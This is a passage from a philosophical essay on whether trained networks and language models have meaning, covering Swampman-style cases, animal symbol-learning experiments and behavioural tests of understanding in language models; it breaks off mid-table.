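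Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, explains why this divides people. Swampman has eyes and hands, and he laughs if you tickle him, so many philosophers think any theory that denies him thoughts must be wrong. Defenders of selected functions ask us to imagine that a man's replica appears just as the man has a heart attack, and that it clutches its chest too. The man's heart is malfunctioning, but the replica's isn't, because it has no function. In the same way, they argue, the replica's visual system isn't supposed to represent edges or faces, so its states can't be wrong and have no content.

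Neural networks provide a less exotic version. Engineers normally start training from random weights. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each stored as 16 binary digits, and its random starting weights happen to match those of the trained peach network exactly. If every setting is equally likely, the chance of this is less than 1 in 10^4,816. The untrained network would output "ripe" for ripe peaches from the first picture onwards, and each of its units would respond as its counterpart in the trained network does. No test of the outputs or the insides could tell the two networks apart, even though no worker has ever rewarded the untrained one.

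Someone who holds the historical criterion has to accept that the lucky network's states are about nothing. There is a reasonable case for accepting this. What many things are depends on their history, even when that history leaves no mark on them. Two patches of red skin can be alike cell for cell, but only the one caused by the sun is sunburn. Lalor suggests that our reluctance about Swampman comes partly from how improbable he is. Anything that looks and acts like a duck is almost always a duck, so we have no useful instincts about exceptions. And philosophers such as Papineau and Millikan regard their theories as accounts of what content actually is, like the discovery that water is H₂O, which intuitions about strange cases can't overturn.

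A further reason is that the same weights can have more than one history. Suppose two packing plants start with identical networks and show them identical pictures of peaches. One plant rewards its network when a worker tastes the peach and finds it ripe, the other when a rater sees that it is red. If the ripe peaches in training are exactly the red ones, both networks receive the same rewards and end up with the same weights. Someone who thinks content depends on what determined the reward can say that one network represents ripeness and the other redness. The lucky network has the same weights as both, and nothing about it favours one content over the other.

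An opponent can draw the reverse conclusion from this example. The three networks will respond to every peach in the same way, for the same internal reasons, so an engineer who wants to predict or repair one of them gains nothing from knowing which one it is. If content makes no difference to what a system does, it is hard to see why we should care whether a system has it. The view the opponent rejects is even harder to accept in Swampman's case, because it implies that he doesn't want to get out of a burning house even when he is inside it screaming for help.

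Søgaard raises a related objection to a view he attributes to Butlin and to Coelho Mollo and Millière, that human feedback gives a chatbot's words reference. Suppose a model is already so good that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The model is identical before and after fine-tuning, yet on this view its words refer to things only afterwards. He adds that engineers copy and back up models all the time, so some copies would understand and others wouldn't.

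Copies are not much of a problem. A copy has its weights because training shaped the original, just as a lamb's heart has its function because of what hearts did for earlier sheep. A model that training leaves unchanged is a harder case. If weight updates depend on how far a reward is from the average, a model that succeeds every time gets no update. Feedback then doesn't explain why the model's states are as they are, so a defender of selected functions should say that such training adds no content. On that view, the two identical models no longer differ in content.

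Lalor agrees that Swampman's states are about nothing at first, but thinks this soon changes. Suppose Swampman appears with his hand already moving to shoo away a fly. He stops if there is no fly, but if there is one, he follows it with his eyes and mutters "This darn fly". By then, Lalor argues, the states that control his hand are about the fly. These states need some contact with his surroundings first, so a Swampman who flashed from planet to planet, with a different kind of insect on each, would never be in one place long enough to think about any of them. Lalor still requires a history that explains why the relevant structures continue to exist, but he allows it to be very short. Millikan and Neander, however, hold that without an evolutionary past Swampman can't even begin to learn.

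If the plant's owners keep the lucky network because its words agree with the taste tests, that agreement soon helps explain why the network's states are still there. However, its weights haven't changed since the first peach, and the explanation depends on the owners' decision to keep it. Lalor's compromise therefore removes most of the strangeness of the historical criterion, but it also makes content easy to get.

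The criteria differ on what feedback contributes to meaning. On the historical criterion, a state is about something partly because reward shaped it. On the behavioural and internal criteria, reward is one way to arrive at a set of weights, and the same weights reached by luck would count equally. In practice nobody reaches good weights by luck, so a network that performs well has almost certainly been trained or copied from one that was. Among real systems, the criteria are more likely to disagree about those that behave alike after different kinds of training.

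### Where recent writers stand

Søgaard sorts recent writers on language models into five groups. Bender and Koller, like Searle, deny that the models have any meaning. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the models have relations between concepts, but not reference. Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch and others attribute reference to the history of the words, while Butlin, as well as Coelho Mollo and Millière, attribute it to feedback. The fifth group, which has included Søgaard, attributes it to the way the models' internal states mirror the structure of the world. Søgaard's own view combines internal structure with external history, so that models can have reference with or without feedback.

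The groups that defend the models all appeal to something beyond fluent output, whether the models' insides, where the words came from, or how training shaped the states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine five conditions that philosophers have placed on internal representation, including carrying information, affecting behaviour and arising by selection, and argue that language models meet them all. They are much less sure that the models have beliefs and desires, which depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They found the evidence for this suggestive but inconclusive, so even a follower of Dennett, who asks only about behaviour, can reasonably withhold judgement on whether the models have beliefs and desires.

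The table shows how the criteria apply to the four main cases. Internalism about content has no column because here it implies only that the chance duplicate's states have the same content as the trained model's.

| Case | Right behaviour? | Right processing? | Conscious understanding? | Right history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Yes, up to the length of its stored conversations | No | No, according to Searle | No, because people wrote the entries and no training shaped them |
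| Chinese Room | Yes | Depends on the rules | No, according to Searle | Only if feedback shaped the rules |
| Chance duplicate of a trained model | Same as the trained model | Same as the trained model | Same as the trained model, if it runs on the same kind of hardware | No, at least at first |
| Trained language model | Depends on how it does in tests | Disputed | No, according to Searle, if it has only its program | Yes, if training counts as selection |

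## Did animals trained by reward learn what their symbols meant?

Long before engineers trained language models on people's ratings, psychologists rewarded animals for using symbols and had much the same arguments about the results. If a chimpanzee presses the key for "banana" and gets a banana, it may have learned what the key stands for, or only that pressing it brings fruit. Both would lead to the same presses in ordinary training, so researchers had to invent tests in which they would lead to different ones.

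### The horse and the questioner

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, a retired teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had trained him for years with lessons and food rewards. Hans could also answer strangers when von Osten was away, so trickery seemed unlikely.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what the horse, Hans, could see. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer, but rarely when they didn't. Hans also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst noticed that, without realizing it, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof after asking a question and raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw the head rise.

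Reward had therefore taught Hans to tap the number the questioner expected, which was usually the right answer. If a questioner had thought that seven and five make thirteen, Hans would presumably have tapped thirteen times. Since then, careful tests of trained animals have been blind, meaning that nobody the animal can see or hear knows the right answer.

People can also prompt an animal openly without realising how much they are doing it. In the 1970s, Herbert Terrace's team at Columbia University taught signs from American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim. Nim often produced several signs in a row, which Terrace at first took for simple sentences. The team then studied videotapes of the lessons and found that Nim usually signed just after a teacher had signed to him, often repeating some of the teacher's signs. His longer strings mostly repeated signs instead of adding information.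 Terrace concluded in 1979 that Nim had not learned to make sentences. Nim's individual signs may still have meant something to him, but a written list of an animal's utterances can easily mislead if it leaves out what the teacher did first.

### A conversation between pigeons

In 1978 the psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues reported that two chimpanzees could tell each other about hidden food. One chimpanzee watched an experimenter hide the food, then pressed a key with the symbol for it. If the other chimpanzee then used the same symbol to ask for the food, both got some. The researchers described the exchange in terms of intentions, knowledge and the flow of information.

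B. F. Skinner, the best-known defender of explaining behaviour by its history of reward, set out with two colleagues to get a similar result from pigeons. Epstein, Lanza and Skinner (1980), in *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons*, describe how they trained two birds, Jack and Jill, separately for five weeks:

1. Jill learned to peck a key marked R, G or Y when she saw a red, green or yellow light. Jack learned the reverse, pecking a coloured key when he saw a letter. Correct pecks brought grain, and after a wrong one the lights went out for several seconds. Within three weeks both birds were right more than 90 per cent of the time.
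2. The researchers moved Jill's light further and further back into a recess, then covered the opening with a curtain. She learned to push her head through slits in the curtain to see the colour.
3. Jack learned to peck a key marked "WHAT COLOR?" to get a letter, and then one marked "THANK YOU", which gave grain to the other bird, before he chose a colour.

The researchers then put the birds side by side, with a clear partition between them. Jack pecked "WHAT COLOR?", and Jill looked behind the curtain and pecked a letter, which lit up. Jack pecked "THANK YOU", looked closely at the letter and pecked a colour. If the colour matched the hidden light, he got grain too. Random pecking would have produced the right letter and the right colour on about 11 per cent of trials. The birds succeeded on more than 50 per cent in their first session together, although each seemed distracted by the other,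 and on more than 90 per cent after living together in the chamber for five days.

Machines ran the tests, so no experimenter could give the birds cues as Hans's questioners had. To check whether Jill was helping Jack with sounds or gestures, the researchers covered her letters for one session of 135 trials. Jack's accuracy fell to 30 per cent, about what he would get by guessing among three colours, so the information had evidently reached him through the letters.

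Epstein and colleagues called this a "sustained and natural conversation", then described it again without any of the words that make it sound like one. Jack pecked "WHAT COLOR?" because doing so had reliably led to a letter lighting up, and when a letter was lit, two further pecks had brought him grain. Jill looked behind the curtain and pecked a letter because that had brought her grain when "WHAT COLOR?" was lit. The researchers thought a similar account would work for the chimpanzees and for comparable human language.

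They did show that an exchange can look like a conversation even if simple rewards established every part of it. But their second description explains how the birds came to peck as they did, and on Dretske's theory that kind of history gives an internal state its meaning. Millikan's theory suggests that Jill's letter G meant that the light was green, or perhaps that pecking the green key would bring grain, because Jack's response to the letter brought him food only when the hidden light was green. Choosing between these two meanings is the same problem as choosing between the peach and the button.

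### Notes and lies

The pigeons also did things that nobody had directly rewarded. *On Pigeons and People* (Epstein, 1981) describes a follow-up in which the researchers taught each bird the other's role, then removed the partition and put each bird in the chamber alone. Within about 20 minutes, each bird was looking at the hidden colour, pecking the matching letter, walking across the chamber, looking back at the lit letter and pecking the right colour. It didn't need to peck the letter to get the grain. The birds stopped pecking letters when the researchers removed the curtain, which left the colour in plain view, and started again when the researchers put the curtain back.

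The birds seemed to use the letters as notes to themselves. Epstein explained this as two trained routines merging, and no experiment ruled that out. But the birds stopped using the letters when the task became easy and started again when it became hard, and a fixed response to a colour would not have changed in this way.

Rewards could also lead animals to use symbols inaccurately. In the original exchange, Jack gave Jill her grain before he tried a colour, so if she had given him the wrong letter, he would have lost his reward but she would have kept hers. She was accurate because earlier training had rewarded correct letters with grain. Lanza, Starr and Skinner (1982), in *"Lying" in the pigeon*, later taught two birds to report hidden colours to each other, then rewarded reports of red more than reports of yellow or green. Both birds for a time reported another colour as red.

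Lopsided rewards would distort the peach network's use of "ripe" in the same way. We can call the pigeons' reports false only if the letter still meant *red* when they pecked it for yellow. Their earlier training supports that interpretation, because they had been rewarded for pecking this letter only when the light was red. But if the new rewards had continued long enough, a defender of selected functions would have to consider whether the letter's meaning had changed.

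People can easily use a symbol in a case they have never been rewarded for, but the pigeon experiments did not test whether the birds could. The birds used the same three letters for the same three colours throughout, and the researchers had trained every match between them.

### Foods and tools

Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and colleagues (1980) gave a test of that kind to three chimpanzees, Sherman, Austin and Lana, who had already learned to use lexigrams, abstract shapes on a keyboard that don't look like the things they stand for. *Reference* reports that the chimpanzees first learned to label three foods with a lexigram for "food" and three other objects with a lexigram for "tool". They practised with the objects, then with photographs, and finally with the objects' lexigrams.

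The researchers then tested Sherman and Austin on many items left out of this training. The chimpanzees could sort new foods and tools, photographs of them, and even their names alone. For example, a chimpanzee that knew the lexigram for banana, but had never labelled bananas as food, might see that lexigram and have to choose between "food" and "tool". The name test was blind and counted only the first attempt at each name, because a reward for the first attempt could have taught the answer to the second. A chimpanzee that was guessing would sort ten names without a mistake about once in 1,024 tries.

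This was better evidence of reference than ordinary naming because a lexigram's shape doesn't show whether it names a food, and no reward had linked the lexigram for banana to the one for "food". The obvious explanation is that the chimpanzee connected the two through something it had learned about bananas. If so, the banana lexigram stood for the fruit even though no fruit was in view.

Lana learned the first six items too, but failed the test, even though she had once seemed the most accomplished of the three. She had learned to request things from a computer by pressing lexigrams in the right order, and could tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues concluded that an ape can use symbols much as people do without understanding that they represent anything. But Lana was only one animal, and her training differed from the others'. Sherman and Austin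 had practised with people and with each other, while Lana had worked mostly with a machine, so the comparison can't show which part of Sherman and Austin's training made the difference.

### Did their mouths water?

Jack and Jill's trainer gave a simpler explanation of the sorting in *"Representation" in the Chimpanzee* (Epstein, 1982). He pointed out that, for months, the lexigrams for foods had appeared with food far more often than the lexigrams for tools had. The food lexigrams would come to make a chimpanzee's mouth water, by the same process that made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a bell. The chimpanzee could then sort correctly by choosing "food" when its mouth watered and "tool" when it didn't. This rule would work for new foods, photographs and lexigrams, even if none of them represented anything to the chimpanzee.

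The explanation also predicts particular mistakes. Knives and cutting boards often appear with food, so the animals should tend to classify them as foods. Epstein noted that Savage-Rumbaugh's team had reported such errors.

This account does not easily explain Lana's case. Her lexigrams for food had also appeared with food for years, so they should have made her mouth water too, and the first stage of the training should have taught her the same rule. Epstein did say that conditioning was probably not the whole story. He could also reply that Lana's history differed in some important way, but he would then need to identify the difference.

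Even if he was right about salivation, the lexigrams may still have meant something. If the lexigram for banana causes salivation only because bananas once did, it is still linked to something in the world, though very crudely. Salivation can distinguish a banana from a hammer but not from an orange, so the sorting test shows at most that a name carried the information "food" or "not food".

A harder test would use categories that appetite can't separate, such as fruit and vegetables, or tools for cutting and tools for digging. Epstein wrote that even if chimpanzees could sort symbols for two classes of things that had appeared with food equally often, this would not be evidence of representation and would only call for a more elaborate analysis of the causes. By that standard, no sorting test could show that an animal's symbols represent things. So Epstein and Savage-Rumbaugh disagreed partly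 about experiments and partly about whether "representation" explains behaviour at all.

### What a symbol excludes

In *Symbols Aren't Simple*, the anthropologist Terrence Deacon tried to explain how words differ from conditioned associations. Suppose a rat learns that the sound "food" comes just before food drops into a tray. If the food stops coming, the rat gradually stops responding to the sound. But people who read and talk about skunks almost never have one nearby, and they don't forget what the word means. Deacon argues that words are also connected to one another, and that these connections preserve a word's link to the thing it refers to when that thing is absent.

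In their early lessons, the chimpanzees Sherman and Austin had to press two lexigram keys in order, such as "give" and "banana", to make a machine deliver food. The trainers started with two verbs and four foods or drinks, and taught each pair separately. When all the keys were available at once, some chimpanzees kept repeating the last pair they had learned, and others strung together every lexigram they knew, as in "banana juice give".

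Six keys allow 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of different lexigrams, but only four are correct if each food or drink goes with one verb. The animals had received rewards for those four and had to work out for themselves that the other 26 were wrong, which they didn't do at first. According to Deacon, the chimpanzees Sherman and Austin eventually solved the problem and began to use the lexigrams as true symbols, whose uses depend on one another.

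Deacon's account resembles Piantadosi and Hill's view of concepts, and it raises the same question of how a set of relations comes to be about bananas. Deacon considers a learner's correct use of a word in a new setting fair but not convincing evidence of understanding, because the new setting may resemble an old one. For example, a pigeon that has learned to peck for one photograph of a tree will often peck for another. Savage-Rumbaugh's test avoids much of this problem because its symbols are arbitrary shapes, which don't resemble each other just because they name foods.

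### Speaking and listening

A child who learns to say "peach" when she sees one can usually pick out a peach when someone else says the word. Jack and Jill showed no sign of this ability until the researchers taught them each other's roles. Psychologists call it symmetry. To test for it, they teach an animal to choose B when it sees A, then check whether, without further training, it chooses A when it sees B.

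Some researchers suspected that animals failed such tests because they had too little experience of matches that work in both directions. The chimpanzees Sherman, Austin and Lana had learned many such matches in their language training. Dugdale and Lowe gave Sherman and Lana standard symmetry tests under controlled conditions, and both chimpanzees failed.

Sherman had passed the sorting test that Lana failed, but both failed the symmetry test. How much this failure counts against Sherman depends on the theory of meaning. A frog's signal for a fly doesn't need to work in reverse to be about flies, so someone who bases meaning on selected functions can regard symmetry as irrelevant to whether Sherman's lexigram was about bananas. Symmetry matters more to anyone who thinks that using a word requires taking part in a shared practice in which each person both speaks and listens.

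The tests used with these animals can each exclude some explanations of a correct response, but leave others open:

| Test | What success can rule out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody present knows the answer, or a machine runs the test | Cues from people | A rewarded response to the item itself |
| The item is new, and only the first attempt counts | A separate rewarded response to each item | Resemblance to old items, or a shared association such as food |
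| The thing is out of sight | A direct response to the thing | A response to the symbol, learned when the two appeared together |
| The animal both produces the symbol and responds to it | A habit that works in only one direction | Two habits, each trained separately |

Irene Pepperberg used several of these precautions in three decades of work with Alex, an African grey parrot who learned to say English words for objects, colours, shapes and materials. When Alex named an object correctly, he got that object rather than food, or could ask for something else, which helped to separate naming a thing from asking for a treat. In tests, Pepperberg sat with her back to him and repeated aloud what she heard him say. She didn't know what the examiner was holding, so the right answer couldn't influence how she interpreted his speech. The test was not fully blind, because the examiner could see the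 object, but examiners mixed different kinds of question to make the next answer hard to guess.

In one series of tests, an examiner showed Alex two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" For a green wooden square and a blue wooden square, the correct answer to "What's different?" is "colour", and the correct answer to "What's same?" is "shape" or "material". Alex scored well above chance, and did as well with new objects as with familiar ones. Neither a response learned for each object nor a conditioned reflex such as salivation can explain this, since the same two objects call for different answers depending on the question. These tests are some of the best evidence that an animal trained with rewards and human models learned how its words relate to one another and to things, though the evidence comes mainly from one bird in one laboratory.

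Many pet owners teach dogs to press buttons that play recorded words, such as "outside". A dog that presses "outside" and gets a walk might have learned only that this button, in this place on the floor, leads to a walk. In 2024 Amalia Bastos, Federico Rossano and colleagues tested how 59 of these dogs responded when a person said a word or pressed its button. The dogs behaved appropriately after words for playing and for going outside, whether the word was spoken or played by a button, and whether the person was their owner or a stranger. The researchers did not report the same result for words about food.

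Since the dogs responded to strangers and to spoken words, they weren't relying only on their owners' body language or on where a button was. But a dog that hears "outside" and runs to the door could have learned that the word refers to the outdoors, or that it comes before the door opens. To tell these apart, we would need to use "outside" when it doesn't signal a walk, such as in a question about where the dog left its ball.

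## What can tests of behaviour show about language models?

Unlike a dog that presses an "outside" button, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text by people who understood their words. Next-token prediction trained it to continue that text as they would have. If someone who understands "outside" would say that the dog left its ball in the garden, the model will tend to say so too, whether or not it understands the word. Its right answer is evidence of understanding only if a system without understanding would probably have got the question wrong.

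Suppose one system understands a subject and gets 95 per cent of questions right. Another relies on a shortcut, a rule that often gives right answers without using the ability being tested. It gets 90 per cent of ordinary questions right, but only 30 per cent of questions designed to defeat the shortcut. The system that understands is only about 1.7 times as likely as the other to get ten ordinary questions right in a row. It is about 3.2 times as likely to get a single specially designed question right, so one right answer to such a question is better evidence of understanding than ten to ordinary questions. It is about 100,000 times as likely to get ten specially designed questions right in a row.

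A model can also answer correctly because of contamination, meaning that its training data include the test questions and answers, or close copies of them. New, unpublished questions prevent this, but they don't prevent shortcuts, because people tend to write new questions much like the old ones. If every unripe peach in a test is green, the rule "green means unripe" will work just as well on new questions about green peaches. Clever Hans could answer sums he had never been asked before, because questioners moved their heads in the same way for new sums as for old ones.

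### What did the score measure?

In 2026, models score close to the maximum on many benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare them. A score of 98 per cent may reflect understanding or a very good shortcut, and it leaves few mistakes that we could use to tell which.

A score can also depend on the tools that testers often connect to a model, such as a calculator or a search engine. For example, a model might get about half of a set of long multiplications right by itself but nearly all of them right with a calculator.

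The model and the calculator earned the higher score together. Using a calculator isn't cheating, since someone who needs paper to multiply large numbers may still understand multiplication. But if we want to know what training taught the model, we need to separate the model's contribution from the calculator's. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, ask testers to record whether each part that contributes to a result belongs to the system or to the testers' equipment. For the system's own parts, testers should also record whether the system learned them, copied them from elsewhere or got them from a designer. By that standard, the calculator's contribution to the higher score came from engineers.

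### Old words in new places

Researchers can make memorised answers useless by assigning familiar words to new positions. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave text-only models small grids made of characters, with examples of what a word such as "left" meant there. They then tested whether the models could apply related words missing from the examples, such as "right". They did the same with colours.

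They also rotated the grids. If a quarter-turn moves "up" to the right-hand side, it should move "right" to the bottom and "left" to the top. A model that had learned how the four directions are related could work out the rest from one or two examples, while one that had only memorised where "left" usually goes would get this wrong. Knowing the relations would not help if someone shuffled the words at random instead.

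Smaller models such as GPT-2 struggled with these tasks. The largest, a version of GPT-3, learned the words in its examples and correctly applied several that were not in them. Patel and Pavlick concluded that a model might learn enough from text about how concepts are related for a few examples to connect them to the world. This would make learning from Harnad's dictionary less hopeless, because a reader who had worked out how its words are related might need to learn only a few of them from outside it.

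However, the grids were also made of text, so success showed only that the model could match one arrangement of symbols to another, not that it could match a word to an actual direction. Failure would be hard to interpret too, because people who know what "left" means often move the scissors the wrong way when they cut their own hair in a mirror.

Quigley and Maynard built a small agent that acts in a grid and tested whether it could combine words it already knew. The agent interpreted all six of its basic symbols accurately, with the largest error, for "west", at 0.098 against the testers' standard. Yet it failed a combination they had left out of its training. It would have succeeded if it had combined its own interpretations of the separate words by the testers' rule, so the fault lay in how it combined the words, not in what it had learned about each one. An average score would have hidden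 this. A person who knows "north" and "west" can usually go north-west without a lesson, so this failure suggests that the agent lacked an ability ordinary speakers have.

### Explaining a rhyme and writing one

A teacher will usually assume that a student who can explain what a haiku is can also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when we can make the same assumption about a model. They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that gives each relevant piece of text a 1 if it fits the concept under that interpretation and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is *f\**. A keystone is a smallest set of questions on which every incorrect interpretation a person might have gives at least one wrong answer.

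Keystones are possible because people's mistakes follow patterns. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. But a model might make mistakes that no person makes, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still misinterpret the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after villages that were only painted fronts. In their main example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

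"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Some of the poems used came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models were unlikely to have seen them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still misclassified about 28 per cent of examples, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to write or edit an example.

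This is good evidence that a model can define a concept without being able to use it. It is weaker evidence that models differ from people in this way, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. They only gave examples of mistakes they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. Many students can also recite a definition but fail to apply it.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly answered this by requiring some correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that the extra requirement helped only a little. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right. Someone who answers 95 per cent of such questions correctly would get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time.

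The models are also old, and the paper's results varied a lot between them. In a separate test, each model had to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge what it had produced. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted the instruction 32 per cent of the time. For o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, the figure was under 2 per cent. Yet when o3-mini wrote exam questions, answered them and graded the answers, about a third of its grades were not what they should have been if it understood the material.

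A failed test shows different things under different theories of meaning. If a concept's meaning is its role among other concepts, a model that can define "haiku" but can't recognise one has only part of the meaning. If a word can inherit its reference from the community that uses it, the model's word may still refer to haikus, just as it does when a bad poet uses it.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

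The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and Isaac Newton later explained its movement by a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that learns to make Kepler's predictions also learns Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

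They then trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed little help, but its predictions of force were poor. With more training examples, they used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them wrong. Three of them didn't include distance at all. When they gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of suitable data.

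Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with the board game Othello. They first trained networks to predict legal moves, then gave each network a hundred small new tasks. Each task assigned every board position a random label of 0 or 1. Two different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that relies on the position should give both the same label. One type of network scored 0.703 on this measure after training on move prediction and 0.708 without it. On a second measure, of how well the network distinguished different positions, this training lowered its score from 0.843 to 0.624.

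The trained networks tended to treat two positions as the same if they allowed the same next moves. This matters for Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that predicting moves can give a network internal states that are about the board. Training scored each prediction only against the next move, so the network may have carried over to new tasks only what that move depended on. The same uncertainty arises with the frog, whose snapping could be about flies or about small, dark, moving things.

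A network that fails the test for Newton's law may still have states that are about something. Kepler would have failed it too, and his word "Mars" still referred to Mars. The failures also don't show that language models lack such laws, since these networks saw only coordinates or moves, while a language model has also read physics textbooks. But a language model could recite Newton's law from those textbooks, so reciting it is little evidence that the model has the law. The most useful part of the method is testing a model on a few examples of something new, when it has no answer to remember.

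### The same situation in other words

If a model understands a situation, rewording the description should change its answers only if it would change people's answers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' answers about moral scenarios didn't consistently match people's answers after the researchers reworded the scenarios. Llama-3.1 70b and CENTAUR, a model trained to predict human behaviour in experiments, matched people's answers more closely than the other two models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

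People's answers also depend on wording, so to pass such a test a model needs to change its answers when people change theirs. But a mismatch is stronger evidence that a model is a bad substitute for people in experiments than that it doesn't know what the words mean. Block's Martians, for example, could understand a moral question and still answer it differently from any human.

A match between a model's behaviour and people's can also mislead. Gamblers tend to take more risks while a loss is still on paper than after they have settled up. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a test on a language model can convey this difference only by how it describes the loss. A model could copy the human pattern by reacting to the wording, without representing whether the loss is final.

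The best comparisons give people and models the same new questions. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) does this with stories in which, for example, Ann puts a peach in a drawer and someone moves it while she is out. To say where Ann will look for it, you have to consider what she believes. Trott and colleagues wrote new stories like this in 2023 and collected people's answers, but tested only one model. The 2026 paper extends the test to 41 models with public weights.

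With so many models, researchers can compare the size of the effect in people with the range of effects in models. If models trained only on text are as sensitive to Ann's beliefs as people are, patterns in language could be enough to pass the test, and people might be using those patterns too. The test would then be weaker evidence about both models and people. If no model matched people, people would presumably be using something more than those patterns.

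### Inherited constraint and live correction

Many questions test whether a model can find out a fact, though they seem to test whether it knows what a word means. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) separates the two. A model can say that the Elberta is a freestone peach partly because growers have cut open Elbertas for generations and corrected anyone who got this wrong, which shaped the text the model learned from. Reynolds calls this kind of inherited constraint derivative answerability. It requires that the corrections followed the facts, so a model trained on propaganda would inherit mainly what had persuaded audiences.

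But no past correction can tell the model whether the peach in your hand is ripe. For that, it needs what Reynolds calls a live route, by which a new fact can change what it says now. You might show it a photograph, or cut the peach open and tell it what you found. A route can correct mistakes only if:

- information about the fact reaches the system;
- the system can register a mismatch between the fact and its answer;
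- the check doesn't repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch;
- the mismatch is specific enough to show what needs changing;
- the system can make a change in time that brings the answer closer to the truth.

Reynolds uses "the system" to mean the model and any tools, records and human reviewers connected to it for the task, so a model and its calculator would count as one system.

Training with automatically checked reward meets all five conditions if the checker is good enough, but only while the training lasts. Afterwards, the effects of the corrections remain in the model, but it no longer has the checker. In Reynolds's example, a model that learned arithmetic from a checker still can't determine whether today's figure is right.

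Reynolds therefore predicts that each kind of feedback or extra equipment should help with some tasks and not others:

| What engineers add | Where it should help | What it should leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings in training | Conversation, and facts that the raters could check | Facts that the raters judged by how the answer sounded |
| Automatic checks in training | The kind of task that the checker covered | Facts that changed after training |
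| Comparing several of the model's own answers | Contradictions and slips in reasoning | Mistakes that all the answers share |
| Searching records | Recent or well-documented facts | Questions that need a new measurement |
| A camera | Recognising what is in view | Exact measurement |

He proposes a test with two sets of medical questions, one that depends on published guidelines and one that depends on a new measurement from a particular patient. Searching records should help mainly with the first set, and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If searching helped equally with both, that would count against his distinction.

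Reynolds doesn't report running this test on real models, and success wouldn't clearly favour his theory. As he admits, the simpler view that models do better with more relevant information predicts the same result. He wants his account to predict results for new combinations of equipment and task better than the simpler view does. He also accepts that behaviour alone can't identify how a system works, because we can always describe an improvement as the system having more usable information.

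The distinction is still useful for interpreting failures. Reynolds doesn't deny that a model's words refer. Someone on the telephone can't tell whether the peach in your hand is ripe, but we wouldn't conclude that she doesn't know what "ripe" means. Similarly, when a model invents a laboratory result, this may show only that it had no access to the laboratory. We would learn more by giving it the result and seeing what it concludes.

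### Can a test in words detect grounding?

Cojocariu thinks no test in language can distinguish a grounded speaker from a system that has mastered language well enough. He argues that language preserves the public pattern of a word's use but leaves out the experience that connects the speaker with the thing. A model trained on that pattern can reproduce it, and examiners who read the model's answers see only the pattern. The model even learns how people write differently about a dog in front of them and about dogs in general. He compares the result to a map drawn by a person who never left the office, which still marks the regions that someone surveyed.

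Part of this claim is almost true by definition. If "enough mastery" means being able to answer any question as a grounded speaker would, then no question can distinguish the system from a grounded speaker. Block used a lookup table to make the same point about intelligence. But we may never encounter a system with that much mastery, and a weaker system's answers can show that it isn't grounded.

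Cojocariu's own story about Mars describes a verbal test that would work. The settlers' old model suggests stepping outside for fresh air, which no settler would say after a moment's thought. In Reynolds's terms, the test detects whether news from Mars can reach the speaker, which is different from grounding as Cojocariu defines it. Somebody on Earth who hadn't heard about the move might give the same advice, and the model could pass if a settler typed in a description of the planet.

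Cojocariu's theory limits what any test of behaviour can show, whether it tests words or actions. On his view, a robot might pick every ripe peach in an orchard and still lack grounding if it hadn't learned through encounters that mattered to it. To decide whether the robot was grounded, he would have to find out how it had learned.

Theories that base meaning on selected functions also make history matter, but tests of behaviour can show more under these theories because real models have training records. If we know which conditions led to reward, we can use behaviour to find out which of them now controls a model's words.

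### What does feedback add?

A language model can already use a word correctly before anyone rates its answers, so a high test score after training on feedback doesn't show what the feedback contributed. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model before and after that training, and include cases where the true answer differs from the one raters would approve.

Suppose they write statements about peach varieties. Half are true and half are false, and within each half, some sound convincing to most people and some don't. A base model says which statements are true. The researchers then train two copies of it. The first copy gets feedback from raters who go by how a statement sounds, and the second from raters who check each fact in an orchard. The test uses statements that neither group of raters has seen. The results might look like these invented ones:

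| Statements the model calls true | Before feedback | After ratings by sound | After ratings by checking |
|---|---|---|---|
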